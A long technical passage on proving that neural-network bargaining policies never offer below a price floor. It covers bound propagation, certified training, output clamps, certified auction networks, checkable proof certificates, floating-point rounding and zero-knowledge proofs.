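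Each row has only one trained network, and the deeper networks also have more neurons, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. But the number of neurons alone is a poor explanation. The same tests left no images undecided for a classifier with 107,496 ReLUs that was trained to be easy to verify, although that classifier labelled only 29% of images correctly.

If loose early ranges cause many of these failures, tightening them should help. Liao and colleagues computed the range of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, with a small mixed-integer program that treats only the most important ReLUs exactly. On the 5 × 100 network, tightening the second layer's ranges made the third layer's ranges much tighter. They used this method on images that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle quickly. Across six hard networks, the share of undecided images fell from 20–58% to 8–15%, with an average time of 46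 to 420 seconds per image.

### Shallow policies with few inputs

A price policy with few layers and few inputs can avoid most of this problem. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) showed in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that the time to verify a shallow ReLU network grows only polynomially with its number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. Their algorithm solves a linear program for each region of the input space in which no neuron switches on or off.

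The number of pieces grows quickly with depth. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit that grows like n^(hd) for h hidden layers of n neurons and d inputs. For 64 neurons per layer and three inputs, this is about 260,000 with one hidden layer, 69 billion with two and 10²⁷ with five. Branch and bound usually examines far fewer pieces, but Froese and colleagues prove that no method is fundamentally faster in the worst case than listing them all, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

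*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, if the networks can be arbitrarily deep. The proof encodes a 3-SAT assignment in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The layers extract the digits one at a time and check the clauses, while other neurons detect inputs that don't encode an assignment. With only one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time.

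This construction needs inputs with as many digits as the formula has variables. If a policy's only input is a bid in whole cents between $0 and $200, there are 20,001 possible inputs. A seller can prove the policy safe, however deep the network is, by computing the offer for each input and checking that it is above the reservation value.

For policies with more inputs, depth again affects how loose the bounds are. The freight policy of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues has only two hidden layers, so only the 64 neurons in the second layer can have loose ranges.

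When a policy needs to be larger, it is usually better to widen it before adding layers, because widening loosens the bounds less. With random weights and no ReLUs, doubling a single hidden layer from 64 to 128 neurons lowers tightness from 0.156 to 0.11. Putting the extra 64 neurons in a second hidden layer instead lowers it to 0.024.

Repeated rounds can also add depth. If a proof follows a negotiation through ten rounds, with each offer feeding into the next state, a policy with two hidden layers acts like a network with 20 hidden layers. Proving a lower bound on each offer separately avoids this added depth, because the proof can use an input box that includes every possible previous offer.

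## Training or building a policy so that its floor can be proved

A seller who still controls the policy can improve on the bound its existing weights allow. They can train it towards weights that are easy to verify, or add one neuron at the output to guarantee the floor whatever the weights are.

### Putting the bound in the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a bargaining policy, the loss could be minus the average profit (price minus r) over many practice negotiations. Certified training adds a penalty that applies whenever the certified lower bound L over the input region is below the floor c:

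loss = −(average profit) + λ ReLU(c + ε − L).

Here λ weights the penalty and ε is a small safety margin. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* points out, linear bound propagation is fully differentiable, so training software can compute how each network weight affects L, just as it does for profit. The profit term has to stay in the loss because a policy that offers 110 in every state brings the penalty to zero but bargains badly.

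Suppose we train the example seller with interval bounds, a floor of 88 and ε = 0. Its interval bound is 100 − 20 × 1.5 = 70, which is 18 below the floor. Reducing the weight of 20 to 8 raises the bound to 88 and removes the penalty, but it also makes the seller concede less. At a bid of 0 the seller now asks 96 instead of 90, a concession of 4 instead of 10, although the floor would have allowed 12.

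Training could also keep the offers and change how the network computes them. The policy

y(x) = 100 + 20 ReLU(x) − 20 ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(−x))

makes exactly the same offers as the original. Its last ReLU can't output more than 0.5, so the interval bound is 100 − 10 = 90, which is exact. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. In principle, then, a provable floor need not cost the seller anything. In practice, gradient descent may find the first solution instead of the second.

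### Training over the whole input region

Over a region as wide as a floor requires, a single bound would be very loose at the start of training. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, solved this problem for controllers by splitting the region during training. For an offer policy, their loss becomes

loss = −(average profit) + (λ/K) Σₖ [ReLU(c + ε − Lₖ) + μ ReLU(c + ε − y(xₖ))].

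The K boxes together cover the input region, and Lₖ is the certified lower bound for box k. The point xₖ is the input with the lowest offer that a gradient search finds in that box. The first term of the loss makes the result provable, and the second, weighted by μ, removes real violations quickly. After each pass through the boxes, the program halves every box whose bound still fails. It tries each input dimension in turn and cuts along the one that gives the two halves the lowest combined loss.

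To prove that a controller brings a system back to rest from every state in some set, Shi and colleagues needed an extra loss term that keeps the set large. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the set to almost nothing. For a seller, the profit term similarly keeps training from satisfying the floor condition with a useless policy.

The systems tested had two to eight inputs, about as many as a bargaining policy. For a pendulum with two inputs, training took 1.7 minutes and the number of boxes grew from 58,080 to 68,686. For a simplified drone with six inputs, training took 1.5 hours and ended with 29 million boxes, of which 95.6% passed without further splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN then settled the rest. The proof comes from this last step, so training doesn't have to bring the penalty to zero.

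The earlier method trained on individual states that violated the condition. Its drone controller took 1.1 hours to verify, compared with 49 seconds for the new one. The new controller was also provably stable over a region 16 times larger. Part of the gain came from giving the verifier the boxes from training. On a harder version with eight inputs, verification took 0.8 hours when it started from those boxes, but hadn't finished after 12 hours when it started from the whole region.

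### What certified training costs

The loss in performance is best documented for image classifiers. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using the same four-layer network design throughout. Each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its full range. Tightness is the local version described earlier, the exact output width divided by the interval width.

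| Training method | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (on attacked images) | 81.2% | 0.001 | Not reported |
| COLT (no interval bounds) | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R (weak interval penalty) | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR (intervals on a small box) | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| Interval training | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verifier proved that no permitted change gives a wrong label. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers. Going from adversarial to interval training made the bounds about 800 times tighter and lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy despite its loose intervals, because the verifier could make up for the looseness by splitting. But when the permitted change was four times larger, SABR and interval training, both with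 a tightness of at least 0.95, had certified accuracies of about 31%, compared with 28% for IBP-R.

These networks use 3,072 inputs to choose between ten labels rather than to set a price, and nobody can convert 18 points of accuracy into lost profit. A bargaining policy has far fewer inputs to split, which should make tight intervals less necessary, but its proof must cover a much wider region. The results are good evidence that a heavy penalty on loose intervals can hurt performance, but they give little indication of how much it would hurt a seller.

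Newer methods lose less accuracy. Most combine an adversarial loss with an interval loss that makes up only a small part of the total. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a teacher, a network of the same design that has already had adversarial training. The new network learns to imitate the teacher's internal values. Over six runs at radius 2/255, the new networks averaged 81.6% accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy. One teacher reached 88.2% accuracy, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images tested.

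*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains the new network to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead. The network reached 65.1% certified accuracy and 79.2% accuracy, compared with 56.0% and 67.5% for plain interval training on the same seven-layer design. It was still 9.5 points less accurate than its teacher, and almost 20 points less accurate at radius 8/255.

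These figures probably overstate performance somewhat. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test images. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every method did worse. They also plotted the whole trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy for each method. With better settings, one older method gained nearly six points of accuracy over the best published result, and at radius 8/255 the newest methods had little advantage over plain interval training. A seller could similarly train policies with several values of λ and plot profit against the certified floor.

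Using loose interval bounds in the training loss usually gives better certified networks than using tighter linear relaxations. The usual explanation, which both De Palma and Melis and colleagues repeat, is that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and harder to optimise. A seller can therefore train with intervals and use a better method for the final proof.

### A floor by construction

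A simpler method puts the floor in the network's last step:

y(x) = c + ReLU(g(x)),

where g is any network. Interval arithmetic may return a hopelessly wide range for g, but the lower end of a ReLU's output is never below zero, so the interval bound on the offer is at least c. This holds at any depth. Linear relaxation gives the same bound if the last ReLU's lower line has slope 0. With slope 1, the bound falls back to whatever the relaxation can prove about c + g(x), so a verifier should keep the interval bound as well.

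The workshop can add this step to its existing policy by setting g(x) to the old offer minus 88, which makes the new offer the larger of 88 and the old offer. Since the old policy never asks less than 90, no offer changes, but proving the floor no longer needs a split because it follows from the last line of the formula. A buyer can use c − ReLU(g(x)) to keep its offers at or below a ceiling c. The freight policy of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues works in a similar way, because its output is between 0 and 1 and places the offer between two fixed prices.

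A clamp makes verification trivial when the floor is constant and the seller can modify the policy, and the seller should take advantage of that. Harder analysis is still useful when the seller can't modify the policy or wants to know how low its offers go. For the workshop, the clamp guarantees that offers stay at or above 88, while branch and bound shows that the lowest offer is 90.

A clamp can also hide a fault. If a badly trained policy would have offered 60 in half of all states, the clamped version offers 88 in those states. No offer falls below the floor, but the seller loses profit wherever the buyer would have paid more. Bounding g separately would show where the clamp can take effect.

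The clamp also stores c as a constant in the last layer, where anyone who obtains the weights can read it. A verifier can compute an unclamped network's minimum too, but that minimum may differ from c. Analysis of the workshop's original policy reveals 90, its lowest offer. The clamped version reveals 88, the reservation value, even though its offers never go that low. Clamping at 90 instead would avoid revealing the reservation value without changing any offer. Sellers who worry that disclosure would weaken their position in the negotiation can set c further above r.

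Training can also stall at the floor. Where g(x) is negative, the ReLU is flat, so a small change in the weights has no effect on the offer. If g starts out negative in every state, the offer is always c and gradient descent cannot raise it. Starting with a large positive bias in g makes this less likely. A designer can also replace the ReLU with the softplus function, ln(1 + eᵍ), which is always positive and never quite flat. But its slope at g = −5 is only about 0.007, so learning there would be slow. Softplus also isn't piecewise linear, which rules out an exact integer program.

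Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, avoided the flat region by letting an auction's payments vary freely during training and clipping them to the allowed range afterwards. A seller can do the same with offers, but if the unclipped policy often offers less than c, the clipped policy will behave differently from the one that was trained. Adding a penalty of ReLU(c − y) on the unclipped offer reduces this mismatch. The penalty's slope is non-zero exactly where the clamp is flat, so it pushes low offers up during training, and the clamp raises any that remain below c to c.

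### Policies that are monotone in every input

If the price never falls when any input rises, its minimum over a box of inputs is at the corner where every input is lowest. Suppose a seller asks for more when the bid is higher, when its own last offer was higher and when more rounds remain. It then makes its lowest offer when the bid and its previous offer are at their lowest and no rounds are left. Evaluating the network once at that corner gives the exact minimum.

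Non-negative weights in every layer guarantee this behaviour. Interval bounds are then exact too, as Mao and colleagues note, because taking the absolute values of such weights leaves them unchanged. If raising an input should lower the price, that input can enter the network with its sign reversed.

This restriction rules out the example seller's policy, which isn't monotone because its price falls and then rises as the bid increases. With ReLUs, non-negative weights also make the price a convex function of the inputs, so its slope can't decrease as an input grows. Such a network couldn't raise its price quickly over the first few remaining rounds and then level off. Replacing the ReLUs with an activation that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat removes the convexity limit and keeps the policy monotone.

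An ordinary network may happen to be monotone after training, but the seller can't find its lowest offer by checking a single corner of the input range until someone proves that it is. Monotonicity is a claim about pairs of inputs, which is usually harder to verify than the floor itself.

### Checking each offer as it is made

A seller can also leave the policy unchanged and have a short program compare each offer with c before it goes out, blocking or replacing any offer that is too low. This works for policies that output-range analysis can't easily handle, including language models and the policies that draw offers from a normal distribution.

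Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a checking layer of this kind between two language-model agents. It returns a message to its sender if the message breaks a fixed rule, for example by giving the wrong turn number or changing the deadline. If an offer is worse for the sender than the previous one, the layer flags it but still delivers it, which is sensible because an ordinary concession looks the same. None of the bargaining rules concerns a reservation value, but adding a price floor would take only one more line.

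The layer was tested on a task in which two agents divide two goods. Over 30 trials per condition, every negotiation that used structured messages succeeded, with or without the checks. The checks reduced the standard deviation of efficiency (the share of the greatest possible joint value that the agents obtained) from 0.152 to 0.083 for one model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for another. Average efficiency rose slightly for the first model and fell slightly for the second. The experiment and its effects were small, and it didn't measure how well a floor check would work.

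The same experiments show how a check on free text can go wrong. When the agents negotiated without a fixed message format, the program that looked for agreements reported three failures in one set of 30 trials, but two of them were agreements it had missed. In a separate auction test, an early parser took the first number in a reply as the bid, when the bid came last. With that bug, a floor check could approve an offer of 80 that was below the floor because the message mentioned 95 first. A check on a numerical price field doesn't have this problem.

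Blocking an offer may also lose the sale if the deadline arrives before the policy produces a legal one. Replacing a low price with c avoids this, and for a numerical policy it gives the same offers as the clamp. But the clamp is part of the network, while the replacement is a separate check that protects the seller only if every offer passes through it.

### Certified auction networks

The closest economic precedent for a certified offer policy is the work of Curry and colleagues on auctions. They started from RegretNet, a 2019 design in which a neural network runs the auction. The network takes every bidder's bid for every item and returns each bidder's probability of winning each item and how much each bidder must pay. It is trained to bring in high revenue and to make bidders do best by bidding what the items are worth to them.

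Regret measures how far the auction falls short of that second aim. A bidder's utility is the expected value of the items it wins minus its payment. With the other bids fixed,

regret = (highest utility from any bid) − (utility from the truthful bid).

If a truthful bid gives a utility of 0.20 and the best possible lie gives 0.23, regret is 0.03. RegretNet estimates regret by gradient search, changing the bid step by step to raise the bidder's utility. Like a seller's search for low offers, this search can miss the worst case and so underestimate regret.

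The auction must also be individually rational, meaning that a truthful bidder never expects to pay more than its winnings are worth. This is the bidder's version of respecting a reservation value, and RegretNet builds it into the network. For each bidder, the network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of its expected value, as calculated from its bids. Someone who bids 0.6 for an item and has a 50% chance of winning it has an expected value of 0.3. If the fraction is 0.8, the payment is 0.24. Because the fraction is at most 1, the payment can't exceed 0.3.

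To certify regret, Curry and colleagues had to find the best lie exactly, so they encoded the network as an integer program. The ReLUs fit the encoding described earlier, but other parts of RegretNet didn't. They replaced the softmax function that produced the winning probabilities, which uses exponentials, with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and picks the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is nearest to its input. They also replaced the S-shaped function that computes the payment fraction with a piecewise-linear curve.

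The payment was harder, because it multiplies the fraction by probabilities and bids, all variables in the program. One solution was to keep these products and use a solver that can handle them, which made solving slower. The other was to drop the built-in guarantee, let the network output a payment directly and penalise payments above the expected value. This made training unstable, so the new network also learned to imitate an ordinary RegretNet.

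The experiments used two items and either one or two bidders, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training for the networks in the table also included a term that encourages ReLUs to be stable. Times are averages for one set of true values, and the two-bidder rows give results for the first bidder.

| Bidders × items | Individual rationality | Solving time | Regret found by search | Certified regret |
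|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | Built in | 7.2 s | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 1 × 2 | Penalised | 0.034 s | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 2 × 2 | Built in | 5.8 s | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 2 × 2 | Penalised | 5.5 s | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Without the stability term, the built-in versions took 25.6 and 13.9 seconds. Average regret was below 1% of the greatest possible utility, which is 2, although a few sets of values had regrets of about 0.1. Across all the networks in this experiment, average regret from search was 53% to 84% of the certified average. The two averages come from different random samples, so the comparison is approximate.

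The penalty worked less reliably than the built-in rule. Individual rationality was violated in 5.5% of the sampled cases with one bidder and 4.6% with two. The violations were tiny, at most 0.0083, and excluding those cases lowered revenue by about 1% or less. But even one violation disproves a seller's claim that the floor always holds.

Each certificate covers one set of true values and every lie that one bidder could tell. The reported averages come from 1,000 random sets, so they are not a proof for any other set. A price floor is a stronger claim because it has to hold for every state in the input region.

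Auctions with more items took longer. With the penalised version, the average time was 5 seconds for three bidders and two items, 72 seconds for three bidders and three items, and 161 seconds for two bidders and three items. The search for one bidder's best lie grows with the number of items, because the bidder has more numbers to misreport, but not with the number of bidders. Clipping the payments after training, as described above, reduced both the time and the average regret in all three settings.

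*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) divided its reviewers, according to the NeurIPS meta-review. Their biggest concern was its focus on two bidders and two items, but they recommended acceptance as a step in the right direction. The small scale is less of a concern for a price floor, because a policy with three inputs and one output is about as small as these auctions, and verifiers have improved greatly since 2020.

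### How much a gradient search can miss

Designers of later auction networks went back to estimating regret by search. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) retested RegretNet along with two later networks, ALGnet and RegretFormer. Its method first finds the best lie for each item separately, then uses those lies as starting points for a gradient search over all items together.

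With three bidders and ten items, RegretNet's regret was 0.0016, the same as originally reported. ALGnet's was 0.0047, three times the reported figure, and RegretFormer's was 0.366, more than 70 times the reported 0.005. RegretFormer also had the highest reported revenue of the three, which You and colleagues think probably resulted from the violations that its own tests had missed.

The original estimates depended heavily on the search settings, such as the number of starting points. Testing RegretFormer with ALGnet's settings raised its measured regret from 0.005 to 0.144. More computation can help, but it is slow. With five bidders and ten items, an intensive search of ALGnet took 217 hours to find a regret of 0.00524, while the new method found 0.00525 in 1.2 hours.

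The new method is still a search, so even 0.366 is only a lower limit on RegretFormer's true regret. An upper limit would need a certificate, and the largest auctions that Curry and colleagues certified had three bidders and three items.

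## How a counterpart can check the certificate

A seller that has proved its offers never fall below a floor still has to convince the buyer. The buyer needs a precise claim and data it can check on its own computer, because anyone can type "proved: never below 88" without having proved it.

### What the claim has to fix

The statement "for every x in X, y(x) ≥ 88" is only as definite as its symbols. To make it definite, the seller has to fix:

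- the network, meaning every weight and bias to the last digit and the way the layers connect
- the input region X, and what the software does with a state outside it, such as rejecting the bid
- the threshold, including its currency and whether it permits an offer of exactly 88
- the scaling that turns a bid into x and the network's output into a price
- the arithmetic, including how many digits the computer keeps and how it rounds

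The scaling is easy to overlook. Suppose the workshop's software takes 5% off every offer for payment in cash. The network's lowest output is still 90 and the proof is still correct, but the workshop can now offer the lathe for 85.50, which is below its reservation value. On the input side, if a platform raises its highest permitted bid, the network can receive values of x above 1, which the proof doesn't cover.

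### Rerunning a verifier

If the seller shares the policy's weights, the buyer can run a verifier itself, which might take only seconds for a policy the size of the freight network. The buyer then doesn't have to trust the seller's calculation, but it does have to trust the verifier. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that these tools run to more than 20,000 lines of code. A verifier that returns "violated" also gives a counterexample that anyone can test, but there is usually no evidence to check when it returns "proved".

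Verifiers make mistakes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that three of the seven tools returned results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample: 55 from SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA. SobolBox only samples inputs, but the other two compute actual bounds. On ordinary problems, the organisers could spot a false "proved" only when another tool found a counterexample. A buyer who runs one verifier on a private network has no such cross-check. Running a second verifier helps, though the leading tools now use similar methods and could make the same mistake.

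Rounding caused some of the disputes, because some counterexamples violated the claim on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results a second time, accepting any counterexample that came within a millionth of a violation. The counts rose to 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA and 17 for NeuralSAT, and two more tools were added, NNV with 19 and PyRAT with 2. Not all of these are real errors, since the second scoring could treat a claim that holds by less than a millionth as false. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every tool to supply a proof when it reports "proved".

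### A certificate with two leaves

With such a proof, the buyer no longer has to trust the verifier. Proving the workshop's threshold of 88 took one split, on the second neuron, so the proof is a tree with two leaves. Each leaf comes with a few non-negative numbers, called multipliers, that apply to facts that hold for any ReLU. In this case, the facts are that the first neuron's output h₁ is at least 0 and at least x.

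| Second neuron | Offer | Multipliers | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| On (x ≥ −0.5) | 90 + 40h₁ − 20x | 20 on h₁ ≥ 0, 20 on h₁ ≥ x | 90 |
| Off (x ≤ −0.5) | 100 + 40h₁ | 40 on h₁ ≥ 0 | 100 |

In the first row, the checker confirms that

y = 90 + 20h₁ + 20(h₁ − x),

where neither of the last two terms can be negative. The offer is therefore at least 90. This is the same bound as the one from the lower line with slope α = 0.5, because half of the weight of 40 goes to each fact. In the second row, the offer is 100 plus something that can't be negative.

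The checker also has to confirm that the two leaves cover both states of one neuron, or a seller could leave out a case it can't prove. The checker doesn't have to search for anything or know how the seller found the split.

Wrong multipliers can't prove a false claim. Suppose the first row had 10 and 30 instead of 20 and 20. The two terms would add up to 40h₁ − 30x, which leaves a remainder of 10x. That remainder can be as low as −5, so the checker would get a bound of only 85 and reject the certificate, even though the claim is true.

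Isac, Barrett and colleagues were apparently the first to make a verifier produce certificates like this, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Their method relies on a version of Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some list of multipliers proves it. Their certificates start from the opposite of the claim, here that some offer is 88 or less, and derive a contradiction at every leaf. In the first row above, y − 90 − 20h₁ − 20(h₁ − x) must equal 0, but if y is at most 88, the expression is at most −2.

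For a larger network, the checker starts with the network's equations and walks down the tree. At each split it confirms that the branches are the two states of one ReLU, and at each leaf it multiplies and adds. It also checks lemmas, which are tighter neuron ranges that the verifier derived during its search and used further down the tree. The check requires no division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding.

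The certificate can still be very long. Isac and colleagues note that it may be impossible to produce short certificates for every true claim, because a way to do so would prove that NP equals coNP, which is a major open problem.

### Proof sizes and checking times

Isac and colleagues added proof production to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 180 claims about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Marabou proved 113 of them, and the proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed at only 77 leaves, in 16 of the proofs. Another solver with more reliable arithmetic then proved each of those leaves in under 20 seconds, so the claims were true despite the bad multipliers. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than finding them. The certificates don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem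 before the proof begins.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens these certificates by removing lemmas the proof doesn't need. A leaf's total is often further below zero than necessary. In the example, the total of −2 would still be negative without a lemma that contributed −1, so the certificate could drop that lemma. In the table, a proof vector is the list of multipliers for one leaf or lemma, and the figures are averages over the problems that every version solved.

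| Networks | ReLUs | Proof vectors, before → after | Checking time, before → after | Verification time, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers (cersyve) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 s | 87 → 93 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 8 s | 266 → 295 s |
| Digit classifiers (CORA) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s |

The controllers most resemble a price policy. They are about the size of the freight network, and the claims about them cover the whole state space. A buyer could check a typical certificate for one of them in under three seconds. For the digit classifiers, checking the original certificates took longer than finding them, so a certificate doesn't always save time.

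Memory was a bigger problem than time. Without shortening, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu runs exceeded their 16 gigabytes of memory. The simplest version of the method never ran out of memory and proved 107 claims instead of 82, although 29 runs reached the five-hour limit. *PICID* (2025) also uses the multipliers to identify which combinations of neuron states the verifier can skip.

A buyer who relies on a certificate has to trust the program that checks it. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that rounds its arithmetic (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025), so it could in principle accept a flawed proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with exact arithmetic and a built-in theorem prover. By 2025 the project had a machine-checked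 proof that if the new checker accepts a certificate, no counterexample exists.

That assurance makes checking slower. In a test on networks with 32 and 137 ReLUs, the 2025 version confirmed all 456 certificates, averaging about 25 seconds each. Marabou had found the proofs in five or six seconds, and its own checker had taken 0.03 seconds or less. The correctness proof doesn't yet cover the lemmas that Marabou derives from ReLUs, so the test excluded them, although they matter for larger problems.

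A certificate can also leave out the multipliers. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* defines a format that lists only the cases, which for the workshop would be "second neuron on" and "second neuron off". Its checker has about 800 lines of code and solves every case again with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, so the buyer has to trust Gurobi too. But the certificates can come from different verifiers and are short, with a median of 36 cases for NeuralSAT and 180 for α,β-CROWN. On 400 true claims about image classifiers with up to 3,920 neurons, NeuralSAT and this checker together finished 363 within 1,000 seconds each, while Marabou and its checker finished 70.

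### Exact proofs and rounded offers

Most of these proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every step. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting before adding gives 1. As *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains, the error depends on both the precision and the order of operations, so a proof that is sound for the formula can fail for the network as deployed. Checking the proof with exact arithmetic doesn't solve this, because the deployed policy still rounds.

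Rounding has a tiny effect for the example seller. Single-precision numbers near 90 are about 0.000008 apart, so rounding might turn a lowest offer of 90 into 89.99999, which would break a floor of exactly 90 but not one of 88. Larger networks can have larger errors. If a neuron adds 64 terms whose absolute values total 1,000, a standard limit on its rounding error is about 64 × 0.00000006 × 1,000, or 0.004. Errors from earlier layers, scaled by later weights, add to this.

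The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If the seller can show that rounding never changes an offer by more than 0.01, it can prove a floor of 88.01 for the formula and claim 88 for the deployed policy. Verifiers can also use outward rounding, where they round the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. This loosens the bounds slightly but ensures that rounding can't make them false.

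Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, argue that a verifier must allow for rounding both in its own calculations and in the network's. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound under floating-point arithmetic. Newer work such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also aims to certify the network as a machine runs it.

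A clamped policy, with offers of 88 + ReLU(g(x)), avoids the problem. Standard rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and a computer can store 88 exactly, so adding a non-negative number to 88 can't produce a result below 88. Offers therefore stay at or above 88 despite any rounding error in g, as long as g returns a valid number.

### Proving a floor without showing the weights

The checks described so far require the weights, which reveal the seller's whole strategy. A buyer who saw the example seller's formula would know that a bid of 0 gets the lowest price and would bid 0.

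A cryptographic hash lets the seller commit to a network without showing it. A hash function turns a file into a short string, and for a good one, nobody knows how to find two files with the same string. If the seller publishes the string now and reveals the file later, anyone can confirm that the file hasn't changed. The seller should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, a buyer who could guess everything except one weight might try every likely value for that weight until the hash matched the published string.

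The hash doesn't prove the floor. The seller could show the weights to an auditor, who checks the certificate and signs a statement that the network with this hash never makes an offer below 88. The buyer then has to trust the auditor.

A zero-knowledge proof makes the auditor unnecessary, because it convinces the buyer that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that produces such proofs for bounds from CROWN. The seller runs CROWN as usual, then publishes cryptographic commitments to the weights and all the intermediate numbers. A commitment, like the hash with its random number, fixes a value without revealing it.

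The proof then shows that every step of the calculation was correct. For an unstable ReLU, it shows that the upper line passes through both end points and that the lower line has slope 0 or 1. The search for good lines happens outside the proof, which saves a lot of computation. PANDA also handles sigmoid and tanh by checking each line at no more than four points.

PANDA proves that a linear function of the outputs stays below a limit over a box of inputs. A price floor fits this form, since y ≥ 88 means the same as −y ≤ −88. CROWN's lower bound for the example seller over all bids is 60, which is below the floor of 88, so the workshop would need two proofs, one for each side of a split at 0.

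| Hidden layers × neurons | Activation | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | ReLU | 20 to 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| 2 × 64 | ReLU | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |
| 3 × 1,024 | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| 3 × 1,024 | Tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

These times are for one processor core. The network in the second row has the same hidden layers as the freight policy. CROWN alone takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on it. The proof takes 37 seconds, over 400,000 times as long, but that is acceptable for something the seller does once per region. The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters, whereas FairProof, an earlier system, could handle only about 100 parameters.

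The tests don't yet demonstrate a secret, certified price floor. They used versions of the cryptographic components that don't hide the network's weights, and Zhong and colleagues estimate that the hiding versions would increase proving time by a small constant factor. The proofs also apply to a rounded version of the network. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified, but no theorem guarantees that the original network obeys the bound, so a seller would need a margin here too. Azkaban, another 2026 system, accounts for this rounding, but Zhong and colleagues report that it is slower and produces much larger proofs.

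The buyer also learns the number and width of the layers, unless the seller pads the network with dummy ones. The tests covered small neighbourhoods of single inputs, where CROWN's bounds are tighter than over a whole range of bids. Proving a floor over that range might require splitting it into many boxes, each with its own proof.

In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) instead have two parties compute the bound together without showing each other their data. The computation takes 0.1 to 200 seconds and gives the same verdicts as ordinary verification. According to Zhong and colleagues, however, the method assumes that the party with the network follows the protocol, which a suspicious buyer would doubt. It also produces no proof that anyone else can check.

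With a clamped policy, the seller can avoid this machinery by publishing only the last step and keeping g secret.

### Linking an offer to the certified network

A certificate covers the committed network, but the seller could have typed a particular offer by hand or used a different network. A zero-knowledge proof of inference can show that the committed weights produced the offer. To confirm that the floor applies, the buyer needs to know only that the inputs lay inside the certified region X, not their exact values, because the bound holds everywhere in X.

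Such proofs take a lot of computation for large models. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) attributes this to non-linear operations such as activation functions, and adds that fixed-point numbers reduce precision. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds on one core for each token (roughly a word) from a language model with 8 billion parameters. A price policy with a few thousand weights computes one number per round, so its proofs should take far less computation, although most of what remains will probably be fixed overhead. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) are working on short proofs that also hide the network's architecture.

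Hardware attestation is usually much faster, because the policy runs at close to its normal speed. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory and sign a statement that contains the program's hash and its output, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. If the program includes the network, the buyer can compare the hash with the one in the certificate. The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection.

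## Whether a certified floor binds the bargainer

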